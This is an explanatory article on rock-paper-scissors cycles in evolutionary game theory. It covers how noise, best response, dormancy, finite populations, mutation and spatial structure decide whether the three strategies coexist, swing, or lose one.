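In an unequal game, random errors can end the loop. In one example, every win earns 1, but rock loses 2 when beaten, while paper and scissors lose 3. The more often opponents act at random, the more a strategy's payoff depends on how it does against random play, and rock does best there. Once $\lambda$ falls below 1/4, a rare paper-player among rock-players earns less than they do, and rock takes over. At that threshold, a rock-player shows rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Someone who recorded only the gestures would see a stable mixture of all three,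 although only one strategy is left.

Biased errors can have the same effect in a symmetric game. With gains of 1 and losses of 2, Kleshnina and colleagues let scissors-players err at random, while rock-players err towards paper and paper-players err mostly towards rock. A population of scissors resists both rivals when $\lambda$ is between about 0.08 and 0.4, and below that range only a population of rock does. But errors cannot make the coexistence point of a symmetric game attract the population if it would repel the population without them. Errors stop the swings by breaking the loop, whereas mutation leaves the loop in place and replenishes whichever strategy is rare.

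### Switching to the best strategy

Under best-response dynamics, a small fraction of the population revises its behaviour at each moment. Instead of copying others, each reviser adopts whatever strategy currently earns the most, even if nobody else uses it. The equation is $\dot{x} = \mathrm{BR}(x) - x$, where $\mathrm{BR}(x)$ is the corner of the triangle where everyone plays the best strategy. The population moves straight toward that corner until another strategy becomes best, then turns toward the new strategy's corner.

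As before, every draw has a payoff of 0, and $v$ is the payoff of the currently best strategy. Players who revise switch to that strategy and get 0 against one another, so $\dot v = -v$ and the best payoff shrinks towards zero.

- With gains of 2 and losses of 1, every strategy earns 1/3 at equal thirds, and in any other mixture the best one earns more. The best payoff falls to 1/3 in a finite time, and the population stops there. From near a corner this takes $\ln 6$, about 1.8 units of time, during which it changes direction infinitely often.
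- In the ordinary game, the best strategy earns zero only at equal thirds, so the swings fade, although under the replicator equation they would last for ever.
- With gains of 1 and losses of 2, the best strategy earns zero on a whole triangle around the centre, and the population ends up circling it.

The last of these is the Shapley triangle, a limit cycle that the averages under the replicator equation also trace. *Game dynamics and Nash equilibria* (Viossat, 2012) also describes it for unequal gains and losses, where the product test determines whether it exists. If losses are 2 and gains are 1, each side takes $\ln 2$ times the average interval between an individual's revisions, so a full circuit takes about 2.1 of these intervals.

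Lloyd Shapley discovered the pattern in 1964, in a game where two players each respond to the other's past play. In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) prove for games with any number of players that a repeating sequence of choices is stable under best response exactly when it is stable under the replicator equation. They also give an efficient test for stability. The choices come in the same order under both, but the sequence repeats at a steady pace under best response, while under the replicator equation players can stay at each choice longer than at the one before.

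### Noisy choices

Under best response, everyone who revises identifies the best strategy without error. In logit dynamics, a reviser picks strategy $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\pi_i/K}$, so a strategy whose payoff is $K$ higher is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. A small $K$ comes close to best response, and a very large one makes the choice random.

If every win gains $b$ and every defeat loses $a$, swings near the centre grow at the rate $(a-b)/(6K) - 1$, where $K$ is the noise level. The population therefore settles if $K$ is above $(a-b)/6$. Below that threshold it has a limit cycle, because random choices keep it away from the boundary. With losses of 2 and gains of 1, the threshold is about 0.17. The ordinary game, where $a = b$, settles at any level of noise.

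The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* applies all three rules to one payoff table, with gains of 0.55 and losses of 1. The swings grow towards the boundary under the replicator equation, approach a limit cycle under best response, and die out under logit choice with $K = 0.1$, leaving a settled mixture. The review puts the change from cycle to settled mixture at a $K$ of about 0.07, which agrees with the formula. Predicting which outcome occurs therefore requires knowing how people revise their choices as well as the payoffs.

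Limited memory has a similar effect. In the model of *Memory and limit cycles in rock-scissors-paper* (Burridge, 2015), individuals estimate what others do from their last $m$ encounters, and stable limit cycles appear at a critical $m$. Longer memories are an advantage as long as the mixture is stable and the payoffs are somewhat unequal. But once enough individuals have long memories, the population starts to cycle and the advantage disappears. When successful individuals multiply, the population evolves towards the point where cycling begins.

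### Changing in steps

Many plants and insects reproduce once a year, so the shares of their strategies change in jumps. Suppose each individual leaves offspring in proportion to a baseline $c$ plus its payoff. In the ordinary game, the next generation's share of strategy $i$ is $x_i(1+\pi_i/c)$. The three payoffs add to zero, so the product of the three factors $1+\pi_i/c$ is below 1 unless all three payoffs are zero. The product of the shares therefore falls every generation, and the swings widen towards the boundary.

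With a baseline of 10, a small cycle takes about 109 generations, and each cycle is about 20% larger than the last. The swings fade only if gains exceed losses by more than about 11%. Discrete generations thus tend to enlarge the swings, the opposite of mutation's effect.

Discrete time steps matter for other rules too. *Periodic attractor in the discrete time best-response dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2019) treats the version in which a fixed fraction of the population switches at every step, and the shares can end up in a repeating sequence. For logit choice, *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games* (2013) found that a discrete-time model of the ordinary game can reach equal thirds, depending on how many players revise together. If $K$ is 0.1, the population settles only when fewer than about 6% revise at each step, and it overshoots when more do.

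### Four or more strategies

A fourth strategy makes limit cycles possible even under the plain replicator equation, and *Evolutionary games on graphs* also mentions simulations that suggest chaos. In a chaotic population the strategies' shares never repeat, and two populations that start almost alike soon become very different. *Multiple steady states, limit cycles and chaotic attractors in evolutionary games* (2010) found limit cycles with three strategies under logit choice. With four strategies and a weighted version of logit choice, it found a cycle whose period doubled repeatedly until the motion became chaotic.

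In larger games, the strategies that survive can also differ from those in the equilibrium. Viossat built a game from two loops of three strategies, with gains of 1 in both and losses of 3 in the first and 5 in the second. Its only equilibrium is an equal mixture of the first loop's three strategies, yet under best-response dynamics those strategies die out from almost every starting point.

The population leaves the first loop because its swings bring one strategy to a share of 9/13, and a member of the second loop does very well against that strategy. The population does not return, because the second loop also swings. On that loop's Shapley triangle, the best member always earns 0, while outsiders earn −1, so no outsider is ever the best choice. If the loop's members instead stayed at equal thirds, they would earn −4/3 each and outsiders could enter. Viossat proved the same kind of result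 for the replicator equation with seven strategies.

Chaos can also arise with three strategies if there are two populations and members of each meet only members of the other. Chakraborty and colleagues describe an earlier result by Yuzuru Sato and others for the case where one side's gain is always the other's loss and a draw slightly favours one side. The shares never settle, and they can move chaotically. Mutation at equal rates in all directions, even on only one side, makes populations near equal thirds settle there again. In a simulation where both sides had gains of 1 and losses of 1.75, one-way mutation from rock to paper at a rate of 0.05 instead produced chaos.

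### Contests among three

In the forest model of Grilli and colleagues, two seedlings compete for the gap left by a dead tree. Grilli and colleagues also studied a version with three seedlings, in which two compete and the winner then faces the third. They reported that the coexistence point stays where it was but now attracts the population.

In a rock-paper-scissors contest for gaps, a third seedling per gap makes the swings shrink. With two seedlings per gap, the types' shares follow the ordinary game, in which gains and losses are both 1. With three, working out each seedling's chance of winning gives exactly the replicator equation for gains of 2 and losses of 1, so each small swing is about 0.3 times as large as the last. When almost every seedling belongs to the common type, a rare type that beats it wins any gap where it has a seedling. A third seedling gives the rare type three chances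 instead of two to be in each gap, which raises its gain rate from 1 to 2. A rare type that loses to the common one wins almost no gaps either way, so its loss rate stays at 1.

Three-way encounters can stabilise a loop from some starting shares but not others. Griffin and Wu (2023), in *Higher Order Dynamics in the Replicator Equation Produce a Limit Cycle*, added a payoff from groups of three to the usual one from pairs and found an unstable limit cycle. Populations that start inside the cycle settle at the coexistence point, while those that start outside it swing more and more widely. This dependence on starting shares cannot occur in a loop of three strategies with pairwise payoffs alone.

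Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating biodiversity through higher-order interactions and intraspecific competition in rock-paper-scissors dynamics*, simulated three species on a grid, where individuals also kill their own kind, but less often when there is plenty of food nearby. When this effect of food was stronger, each species formed smaller patches, and less movement was enough to drive species extinct.

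That result comes from a grid, but the well-mixed equations support it. Suppose that a species dies at a rate $p$ times the density of the one that beats it, and at a rate $s$ times its own density. The swings then fade if $s$ is more than half of $p$, according to the test for the May and Leonard model. Food that weakens competition within a species therefore removes a stabilising force. In the simulations, the baseline rate within a species was only a tenth of the rate between species, too low to keep all three species alive once individuals moved quickly.

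### Dormancy

Seeds, spores and some bacteria can stay inactive for many generations. Chacón and colleagues modelled this with a dormant pool whose composition, $y_i$, follows that of the active population with a delay:

$$\dot x_i = x_i(\pi_i-\bar\pi) + \alpha(y_i - x_i), \qquad \dot y_i = \beta(x_i - y_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast individuals become dormant and $\beta$ how fast they return. The paper proves that a model with separate individuals and generations approaches equations of this kind as the population grows. With dormancy, populations near equal thirds in the ordinary game converge to equal thirds for any positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The dormant pool reflects an average of recent strategy shares, and individuals who wake up pull the active shares back towards that average.

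Dormancy has to be strong to matter much. If both rates are 0.01, each small swing is about 10% smaller than the last. If both are 1, each swing is 0.4 times the size of the last and takes twice as long as it would without dormancy. With gains of 1 and losses of 2 in the same equations, swings still grow when both rates are 0.1, but shrink slowly when both are 1.

The stability result covers only small disturbances. The evidence for wider swings and larger loops comes from simulations. In a tournament of five types with dormancy, each type's share stayed close to one fifth. With nine types, the shares fluctuated widely, and some types vanished from the active population for generations before returning from the dormant one.

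### The changes side by side

| Change | Gains 1, losses 1 | Gains 1, losses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (replicator equation) | Swings keep their size | Swings grow towards the boundary cycle |
| Mutation in all directions | Swings fade | Limit cycle if $\mu$ is below 0.056, settled mixture above |
| Equal random mistakes | Same swings, slower | Same growing swings, slower |
| Biased mistakes | One strategy may take over | One strategy may take over |
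| Best response | Swings fade | Limit cycle (Shapley triangle) |
| Logit choice | Swings fade | Limit cycle if $K$ is below 0.17, settled mixture above |
| Discrete generations | Swings grow | Swings grow |
| Three seedlings per gap | Swings fade | The forest model has no such case |
| Strong dormancy ($\alpha=\beta=1$) | Small swings fade | Small swings fade slowly |
| Four or more strategies | Limit cycles and chaos become possible, depending on the payoffs | Limit cycles and chaos become possible, depending on the payoffs |

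## How long does a loop last in a finite population?

In a finite population without mutation, a loop of three strategies always ends, because chance eventually eliminates one of them. The average time until this happens grows exponentially with the population size, $N$, if the swings would fade in an infinite population, in proportion to $N$ if they would keep their size, and only logarithmically with $N$ if they would grow.

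The replicator equation does not show these losses because it lets a strategy's share fall to a billionth and still recover. May and Leonard saw this problem in their own three-species model. *Heteroclinic cycling and extinction in May-Leonard models with demographic stochasticity* (Barendregt and Thomas, 2021) quotes their verdict on swings that widen for ever: "Biologically, the behavior (produced by the model) is nonsense". A real population has a whole number of animals, so after a few cycles only one species would remain. Once the first strategy is lost, the loop is broken and one of the other two takes over.

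### One encounter at a time

Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006), in *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, studied a population of fixed size in which two individuals are picked at random at each step. If their strategies differ, the loser switches to the winner's strategy.

Suppose there are 30 individuals, ten for each strategy. The first pair differs with probability 20/29, or about 69%. If it consists of a rock-player and a paper-player, the population becomes 9 rock, 11 paper and 10 scissors. It now contains 110 possible pairs of paper and scissors, 99 of rock and paper, and 90 of rock and scissors. Scissors are therefore more likely to gain a follower next than to lose one, while the opposite holds for rock and paper. In a very large population, this produces the closed cycles of the ordinary game. (One unit of time is $N/2$ picks, so that each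 individual takes part in one encounter on average.)

In a smaller population, the random order of encounters moves the shares from one cycle to another. The product of the three shares, which stays constant in an infinite population, shows in which direction. When a rock-player switches to paper, the product changes by

$$\frac{x_S\,(x_R-x_P)}{N}-\frac{x_S}{N^2}.$$

Averaged over the three kinds of encounter, the first terms cancel and the second terms make the expected product fall at a proportional rate of $3/N$, as Dobrinevski and Frey (2010) show in *Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models*. The expected product therefore halves every $0.23N$ units of time. Since the product is zero on the edge of the triangle, the population drifts towards losing a strategy even though no strategy has an advantage.

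### The time to the first loss

When the deterministic swings keep their size, nothing pulls the population back after a random step, so its distance from equal thirds, the centre of the triangle, follows a random walk. If distance is scaled so that one switch moves the population by $1/N$, the corners are 0.58 from the centre and the midpoints of the sides are 0.29. Near the centre there are about $N/3$ switches per unit of time. The average squared distance in a random walk is the number of steps times the squared step length, which gives $t/(3N)$ after time $t$. The time to reach the edge is therefore proportional to $N$.

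Reichenbach and colleagues estimated that the first strategy is lost after an average time of about $0.62N$. They treated the triangle as a circle with a radius between the two distances above, but their estimate agreed well with simulations of 100, 200 and 500 individuals. Their formula implies that one strategy has disappeared in about 28% of populations by time $N/3$ and in 84% by time $N$. A population of 1,000 would on average complete fewer than 60 turns before losing a strategy. Schütt and Claussen (2010), in *Mean extinction times in cyclic coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors dynamics*, simulated three other update rules and found a mean time of about $0.54N$ in the same units for all three, however strongly payoffs influenced copying.

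When selection alone would make the swings fade, it pulls the population back towards the coexistence point after each disturbance. A strategy disappears only if many unlikely encounters happen before that pull can undo their effect. The number needed is proportional to $N$, and their probabilities multiply, so the chance that a strategy disappears shrinks exponentially with $N$. Doubling the population roughly squares the odds against it. When Schütt and Claussen lowered the loss from a defeat from 1 to 0.8 and kept the gain from a win at 1, the time until the first strategy disappeared grew exponentially with $N$.

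If the swings grow on their own, random encounters only have to start them by pushing the population about $1/\sqrt N$ away from the coexistence point. The distance then grows by a constant factor each turn, which is 3.4 when gains are 1 and losses are 2. A population a hundred times larger starts ten times closer to the point, so it needs only about two more turns to reach the edge. Near the edge, a rare strategy shrinks exponentially until it has less than one follower, which also takes a time proportional to $\ln N$.

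Topaz simulated this case with gains of 1, 1 and 0.5 and losses of 1, 1 and 3. The median time until the first strategy died out was 28 units with 1,000 individuals and 66 with 100,000. Small swings grow at a rate of 0.093 for these payoffs, so starting ten times closer to the coexistence point adds about 25 units, which accounts for most of the increase. Schütt and Claussen had suggested that the time would grow in proportion to $N$ in this case too. Their losses of 1.2 were only slightly larger than the gains, and their populations were probably too small to reveal the logarithmic growth.

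### A critical population size

When the swings would fade, chance and selection push in opposite directions, and chance is stronger in small populations. Claussen and Traulsen calculated the size at which the two balance. In their main example, one individual compares itself with another at random and copies it with probability

$$\tfrac12\,\big[1+w\,(\pi_{\text{other}}-\pi_{\text{own}})\big],$$

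where $w$ is the strength of selection and the payoffs are averages against the whole population. In the earlier mixture of 10% rock, 20% paper and 70% scissors, rock earns 0.5 and paper −0.6. With $w=0.45$, a paper-player who looks at a rock-player copies it with probability 75%, although paper beats rock. The rule also lets individuals copy someone who does worse, with a lower probability, and this is where chance enters.

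With gains of 1 and losses of $s$, Claussen and Traulsen averaged the change in the product of the shares over all possible mixtures. In each step, chance lowers the product by $1/(20N^2)$, and selection raises it by $w(1-s)/(420N)$. The two are equal at

$$N_c=\frac{21}{w\,(1-s)}.$$

For $s=0.8$ and $w=0.45$, the critical size is about 233 individuals. Raising the loss to $s=0.98$ increases it to about 2,330. The critical size also depends on the update rule. It is 469 for the first example if individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoff and their offspring replace random members of the population.

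Even above $N_c$, the population eventually loses a strategy, and the time until the first loss rises smoothly with $N$ through $N_c$. The calculation also gives every mixture the same weight, although a population spends more time in some than in others. The formula is best read as a rough population size below which the replicator equation's prediction of a settled mixture is unreliable.

### Swings that chance keeps going

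Above the critical size, a population can survive for a very long time near the coexistence point without settling there. McKane and Newman (2005), in *Predator-prey cycles from resonant amplification of demographic stochasticity*, explained why, using a model of predators and prey instead of a loop of three. In the deterministic version of their model, the swings fade and both populations settle. When they simulated individuals that are born, hunt and die at random, single runs kept cycling. The average of 500 runs settled as in the deterministic version, because the runs were out of step and their peaks and troughs cancelled.

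The mechanism is resonance. Random births and deaths disturb the population at every frequency, and the population responds most strongly at the frequency of its own fading oscillations. A playground swing pushed at random moments also moves irregularly, but mostly at its natural frequency. Friction limits how far the swing moves, and the rate at which the deterministic oscillations fade similarly limits how far the population fluctuates.

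McKane and Newman expected the effect wherever the deterministic swings fade, which includes any loop of three strategies with larger gains than losses. Its size follows from the random walk above. Each unit of time adds $1/(3N)$ to the squared distance from equal thirds, and under Claussen and Traulsen's rule selection removes a fraction $w(1-s)/3$ of it. At balance, each strategy's share has a standard deviation of

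$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{3N\,w\,(1-s)}}.$$

With $s=0.8$, $w=0.45$ and 10,000 individuals, that is 2.7 percentage points. If each individual chose a strategy at random, it would be less than 0.5 points. The deterministic swings shrink by a third each turn, but an observer would see irregular swings that never end.

Papers often call these swings quasi-cycles. *Beyond Diagonal Noise* (2026) describes later extensions to spatial populations and to more interacting species. *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011) notes that chance can also produce regular cycles between cooperation and defection. A quasi-cycle may look like a limit cycle in a single record, but its swings shrink as $1/\sqrt N$ as the population grows, while a limit cycle's swings stay the same size. In the example, the standard deviation would fall to 0.27 points with a million individuals.

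### Which strategy wins

If the three wins are equally strong, each strategy has a one-in-three chance of being the last one left. If their strengths differ, the strategy with the weakest win usually survives in large populations. Berr, Reichenbach and colleagues found this "law of the weakest" in simulations of the same pairwise rule with unequal rates, averaging 10,000 runs for each case (*Zero-one survival behavior of cyclically competing species*, 2008).

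Suppose that rock converts scissors at a rate of 0.2, while scissors convert paper and paper converts rock at 0.4. The share of scissors stays constant when their gains from paper equal their losses to rock. Rock's slow conversion of scissors keeps those losses small, so a small share of paper is enough to replace them. At the coexistence point, paper has only 20% of the population, and rock and scissors have 40% each. Paper is therefore the most likely to die out first, and rock, which loses only to paper, then replaces scissors.

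The weakest strategy's chance of surviving tends to 1 as $N$ grows. On the cycle where paper's lowest point is one individual in 10,000, rock and scissors never fall below about 65. A short run of bad luck can eliminate paper, but eliminating either of the others would take a far longer run, and this gap widens as the population grows. *Survival behavior in the cyclic Lotka-Volterra model* (2017) reports that the outcome becomes almost certain at about 10,000 individuals.

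In the smallest possible population, with one follower of each strategy, the winner is always the strategy that stays out of the first encounter. If scissors convert paper, two scissors-players and a rock-player remain, and rock wins. In the example, rock and scissors each win 40% of the time and paper 20%. Berr and colleagues call this the "law of stay-out" and found that it describes populations below about 20 fairly well. Above 100, the law of the weakest mostly holds.

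Both laws apply only to loops of three strategies. *Stochastic evolution of four species in cyclic competition* (2012) proposes a more general maxim that the strategy two steps down the loop from the weakest is the least likely to survive. With three strategies, this is the one that beats the weakest, so the law of the weakest follows. In a ring of four, the weakest strategy can itself die out. One simulated ring had rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.9 and 1 for A, B, C and D. The product of the rates is 0.09 for A and C and 0.25 for B and D, so the deterministic equations predict that A and C die out, even though A is the weakest. In 3% of trials, B and D died out instead by chance.

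Berr and colleagues assumed that each winner gains what the loser loses, which keeps the swings the same size. They argued that the law should also hold when swings fade, because the loss of a strategy still depends on how close the population comes to each edge. Simulations can hardly test this, since losses then take exponentially long. Topaz's simulations of growing swings also fit the law, but only for a single set of payoffs. Defenders of democratic institutions had the smallest gain rate, 0.5, and took over the population in 73% of runs with 1,000 individuals and 89% with 100,000. The non-punishing public, which beats defenders, was usually the first to disappear. Among disruptors, rare non-punishers shrink at a rate of 3 while defenders grow at only 0.5, so the non-punishers have a long time to die out before defenders displace the disruptors.

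### When lost strategies can return

Mutation changes the long-run outcome because a lost strategy can reappear. *Multi-strategy evolutionary games* (Hajihashemi and Aghababaei Samani, 2022) treats a population, with or without mutation, as a random walk over all possible mixtures of strategies. With 50 individuals and three strategies there are 1,326 mixtures, few enough to calculate each strategy's chance of taking over from any starting point. Without mutation, the walk stops when only one strategy remains, whereas with mutation it continues indefinitely and spends a definite long-run fraction of its time at each mixture.

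Barendregt and Thomas compared three random versions of the May and Leonard model. When individuals could also die for reasons other than competition, two species soon died out, and the last one eventually did too. Without such deaths, one species survived for good. The third version described groups of nerve cells that inhibit one another in a loop. Its inactive cells occasionally became active on their own, which was enough to keep the loop going, with a finite average time per cycle. Since the first two versions have the same deterministic equations, we cannot predict from those equations alone which species survive in a finite population.

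The fraction of time a population spends at each corner can differ greatly from what one would expect from the payoffs. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, studied All C, All D and tit for tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. All D is the only one of the three that does strictly better against itself than any rival does against it, so a deterministic analysis would favour it. But with mutation, their finite populations moved from All D to tit for tat to All C and back to All D, and could spend almost all of their time at tit for tat.

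This is because each stay lasts until a mutant takes over, and some mutants take over far more easily than others. One example is a population of 100 players in the ten-round game, where giving costs 5 dollars and brings the partner 15. In this example, mutants appear so rarely that each one takes over or dies out before the next appears, and players have a 73% chance of copying someone who earns 10 dollars more.

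- An All D mutant among All C players takes over about 99% of the time, because it exploits everyone.
- A tit-for-tat mutant among All D players does so about 2.2% of the time. It is at a disadvantage until there are about seven tit-for-tat players, and from then on it has the advantage.
- An All C mutant among tit-for-tat players earns exactly what they earn, so it takes over only by chance, 1% of the time. All D mutants almost never succeed there.

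The population therefore leaves All C almost at once, and spends about 68% of its time at tit for tat, 31% at All D and less than 1% at All C. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) calls tit for tat's openness to kinder strategies its Achilles' heel, but a finite population takes a long time to move from tit for tat to one of them.

The result depends on population size. Among 1,000 players, tit for tat has the advantage only once 57 players use it, and a single tit-for-tat mutant takes over in only about one in 40 million cases. The population then spends nearly all its time at All D, unless mutation is frequent enough to produce many tit-for-tat players at once.

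Topaz's simulations show how much a loop with growing swings depends on returning strategies. They count a resurgence each time disruptors rise above half of the population after falling below a tenth. Without reintroduction, 77% of runs with 1,000 individuals had at most one resurgence before a single strategy took over. With 100,000 individuals, the median was two. In other runs an individual about to update its strategy sometimes adopted a random one instead, whether or not anyone else was using it. Resurgences then occurred at every population size and every rate of random adoption that Topaz tried. With 1,000 individuals, the average time between them was:

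| Probability of random adoption per update | Time per resurgence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 24 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 519 |

At the lowest rate, a given strategy reappears only about once every 86 units of time, and many newcomers die out before they spread, so the population spends most of its time waiting for the next strategy in the loop. At the highest rate, that strategy is nearly always already present. In populations of at least 1,000, disruptors held a majority for 19% to 45% of the time, depending on size and rate.

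A finite population with this kind of reintroduction eventually returns to every mixture of strategies, whatever the payoffs. Strategies can therefore resurge repeatedly even when losses do not exceed gains, or when the strategies do not form a loop at all. The speed and order in which strategies replace one another are better evidence than repeated resurgences.

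## What changes when individuals compete only with their neighbours?

When individuals compete only with their neighbours, three strategies in a loop can coexist far longer than in a well-mixed population of the same size. Different places are at different stages of the cycle, so the swings in each strategy's share cancel out across the whole population and no strategy comes close to dying out. This protection fails when individuals move around a lot or when long-range contacts synchronize distant places.

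### The standard simulation

The usual model goes back to the physicist Kei-ichi Tainaka, who introduced it in 1988. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes the procedure:

1. Each site of a square grid holds one individual with a random strategy. Opposite edges of the grid join up, so every site has four neighbours.
2. The computer picks a site at random, and then one of its four neighbours at random.
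3. If their strategies differ, the loser's site switches to the winner's strategy. If they are the same, nothing happens.
4. One unit of time has passed when the computer has made as many picks as there are sites.

Apart from the choice of partner, this is the same pairwise rule as in the well-mixed case, where a population of $N$ individuals loses its first strategy after about $0.62N$ units of time.

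At the start, two-thirds of neighbouring pairs differ. Every win makes two neighbours alike, so patches soon form. In the long run, only about 26% of neighbouring pairs differ. The patches are small and ragged, and their edges advance by about one site per unit of time. Rock patches expand into scissors, scissors into paper, and paper into rock.

A rock site can turn only into paper, a paper site only into scissors, and a scissors site only into rock, so every site cycles through the strategies in the same order. But the timing is random, and each contest affects only two adjacent sites, so distant patches are at unrelated stages. In the simulations, places more than about 30 sites apart show no measurable resemblance. A grid of 1,000 × 1,000 sites contains more than a thousand blocks of that width, and rock rises in some of them while it falls in others. When a simulation of this size started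 with unequal shares, the total shares spiralled inwards to one third each and stayed there, apart from small fluctuations. On a 10 × 10 grid, chance sometimes eliminates a strategy, but the probability falls very quickly as the grid gets larger.

The replicator equation instead predicts that the swings in this game keep their size forever. It assumes that two individuals who meet are no more alike than any other two, which is false on a grid. Correcting for this by tracking how often each pair of strategies sits side by side makes the prediction worse, because the predicted swings then grow. Calculations that track blocks of four or nine sites do predict fading swings. The pair calculation fails because it ignores the short closed paths on the grid, where most pairs of a site's neighbours also share another neighbour. On random networks where each site has six neighbours, such paths are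 rare and the swings do grow.

### Where three patches meet

The cycle can persist on a two-dimensional grid but not in a single row of individuals. In a row, the border between two patches moves steadily towards the loser. When two borders meet, either both vanish or one new border replaces them, so the number of patches only falls and a finite row eventually holds one strategy. *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that the average patch grows roughly as time to the power 3/4.

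On a plane, a patch of rock, a patch of paper and a patch of scissors can all meet at one point. Paper advances into rock, rock into scissors and scissors into paper, so all three borders turn around the point in the same direction and keep sweeping across the surrounding area. The outer parts of each border move at about the same speed as the inner parts but have farther to go for a full turn, so they lag behind and the border winds into a spiral. These meeting points appear and disappear in pairs, with the borders turning clockwise around one and anticlockwise around the other.

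In the standard simulation, the borders are too irregular for the spirals to be visible. The spirals become visible if the rule makes wins that lengthen a border less likely, or if individuals move.

### Movement and the loss of strategies

Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games*, studied a grid with empty sites. A winner kills a neighbouring loser and leaves the site empty, and any individual can reproduce into an empty neighbouring site. Both happen at rate 1 in their main simulations. Individuals also swap places with a neighbour, or move into an empty site next to them, at rate $\varepsilon$. The mobility is

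$$M = \frac{2\varepsilon}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of sites. It is proportional to the area that an individual explores per unit of time, as a fraction of the whole grid.

In a well-mixed population where winners kill losers without immediately replacing them, the oscillations grow towards the boundary cycle, in which each strategy in turn nearly takes over the population. On a grid where individuals compete only with their neighbours and move little, all three strategies persist and form rotating spirals.

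Reichenbach and colleagues simulated grids from 20 × 20 to 200 × 200 sites to find where coexistence ends. They ran each case 500 to 2,000 times and measured the fraction of runs in which two strategies had vanished after $N$ units of time. As the grid gets larger, this fraction approaches zero for mobilities below about $4.5\times10^{-4}$ and one for mobilities above it. Each of the three strategies is equally likely to be the survivor.

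Movement destroys coexistence by widening the spirals. It blurs any pattern that is small compared with the distance individuals travel, so the width of the spirals grows in proportion to $\sqrt M$, and four times the mobility makes them twice as wide. At the critical mobility, they outgrow the grid. No two places are then far enough apart to be at different stages of the cycle, so the whole population oscillates together in ever wider swings, as in the well-mixed model. The rates of killing and reproduction affect the critical mobility but not the critical width of the spirals.

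Mobility is measured relative to the size of the grid, so a larger habitat tolerates more movement. The threshold is a swap rate of 9 on a grid of 200 × 200 sites and 225 on one of 1,000 × 1,000. *Investigating Mobility in Spatial Biodiversity Models through Recurrence Quantification Analysis* (2025) instead measures movement as the probability that an attempted action is a move, and puts the threshold for its grid at 0.998. For bacteria that divide ten times a day on a Petri dish 10 cm wide, Reichenbach and colleagues estimate a threshold of about 500 square micrometres per second. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can explore more than 1,000 square micrometres per second in very soft gel, but much less in firmer gel, so real bacteria could fall on either side of the threshold.

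In *Environment driven oscillation in an off-lattice May–Leonard model* (2021), Bazeia, Ferreira and colleagues removed the grid. Their individuals can be anywhere in a square of side 1, kill the nearest victim within a distance of 0.02, and reproduce only if fewer than a set number of individuals live nearby. Spirals still formed, so they do not depend on the grid. Raising the crowding limit from 5 to 30 individuals made the spirals clearer and the oscillations in total numbers stronger and more regular, with 107 cycles in 10,000 steps at the highest limit. When individuals moved in steps of 0.8, almost the width of the square, one strategy died out and the loop collapsed.

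Movement matters much less if winners take over the losers' sites directly. *Biodiversity in models of cyclic dominance is preserved by heterogeneity* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2016) cites work by Matti Peltomäki and Mikko Alava, which found that movement causes no population-wide swings in this case. This fits the well-mixed theory, in which the swings grow only if some winners kill losers without taking over their sites.

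### A few long-range links

Distant places can influence one another even if individuals do not move. Szabó, Szolnoki and Izsák (2004), in *Rock-scissors-paper game on regular small-world networks*, kept the standard simulation, in which winners replace losers, but let some contests take place over long distances. In one version, they permanently replaced a fraction $Q$ of the links between neighbours with links between random sites, keeping four links per site. In the other, they left the grid unchanged, but each contest had a probability $P$ of being with an individual chosen at random from the whole grid.

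With permanent links, each strategy's total share stays at one third until $Q$ reaches 6.7%. Above that, the whole population oscillates, with swings that grow from zero as $Q$ increases. When every link is random, the path of the shares encloses 98% of the triangle's area. With temporary contacts, the oscillation begins when 2% of contests are long-range. Above 17%, the swings grow over time until only one strategy is left.

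Between these thresholds the population approaches the same cycle from inside and outside, so it has a limit cycle. Three strategies can't have one under the replicator equation, but that result depends on complete mixing. With complete mixing ($P = 1$), the simulation reproduced the closed cycles of the ordinary game, which neither grow nor shrink except by chance. A population that mixes partially can therefore lose a strategy sooner than one that mixes fully.

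Long-range contacts synchronise the patches because they let the overall share of each strategy affect every place at once. When paper is common overall, most long-range contacts that reach a patch of rock come from paper, and new patches of paper form inside it. Rock patches all over the grid then turn into paper at about the same time, instead of each changing only as a border moves through it. This makes paper even more common, and the wave of scissors that follows is even more synchronised. If nearly all contacts are local, random differences in timing break up the synchrony faster than it builds.

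In Szolnoki and Szabó (2004), *Phase transitions for rock-scissors-paper game on different networks*, the same transition appears on other grids:

| Starting grid | Links per site | Fraction of links rewired when swings begin | Outcome as rewiring increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder (two parallel rows) | 3 | 21% | limit cycle, at most 75% of the triangle |
| Square | 4 | 6.7% | limit cycle, at most 98% of the triangle |
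| Triangular | 6 | about 7% | a strategy dies out above about 41% |
| Cubic (three dimensions) | 6 | 1% | a strategy dies out above about 38% |

The fraction at which swings begin depends mainly on the number of dimensions, and very little on how many of an individual's neighbours are also neighbours of one another. With permanent links, whether the swings keep growing depends on the number of links per site.

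Even on a limit cycle, a finite population risks losing a strategy. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, the product of the three shares varies by only a few percent along these cycles, so we can estimate how low each share falls. On a cycle that encloses 98% of the triangle, each strategy in turn falls to about 0.15% of the population, which is 15 individuals out of 10,000, or one or two out of 1,000.

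### Differences between places

Szolnoki and Perc looked for something that could prevent these swings, because long-range contacts and movement are common in nature but population-wide oscillations are rarely observed. They gave each site its own fixed probability that an attack on it succeeds. When these probabilities were random numbers between 0 and 1, the swings never appeared, even if all links were random.

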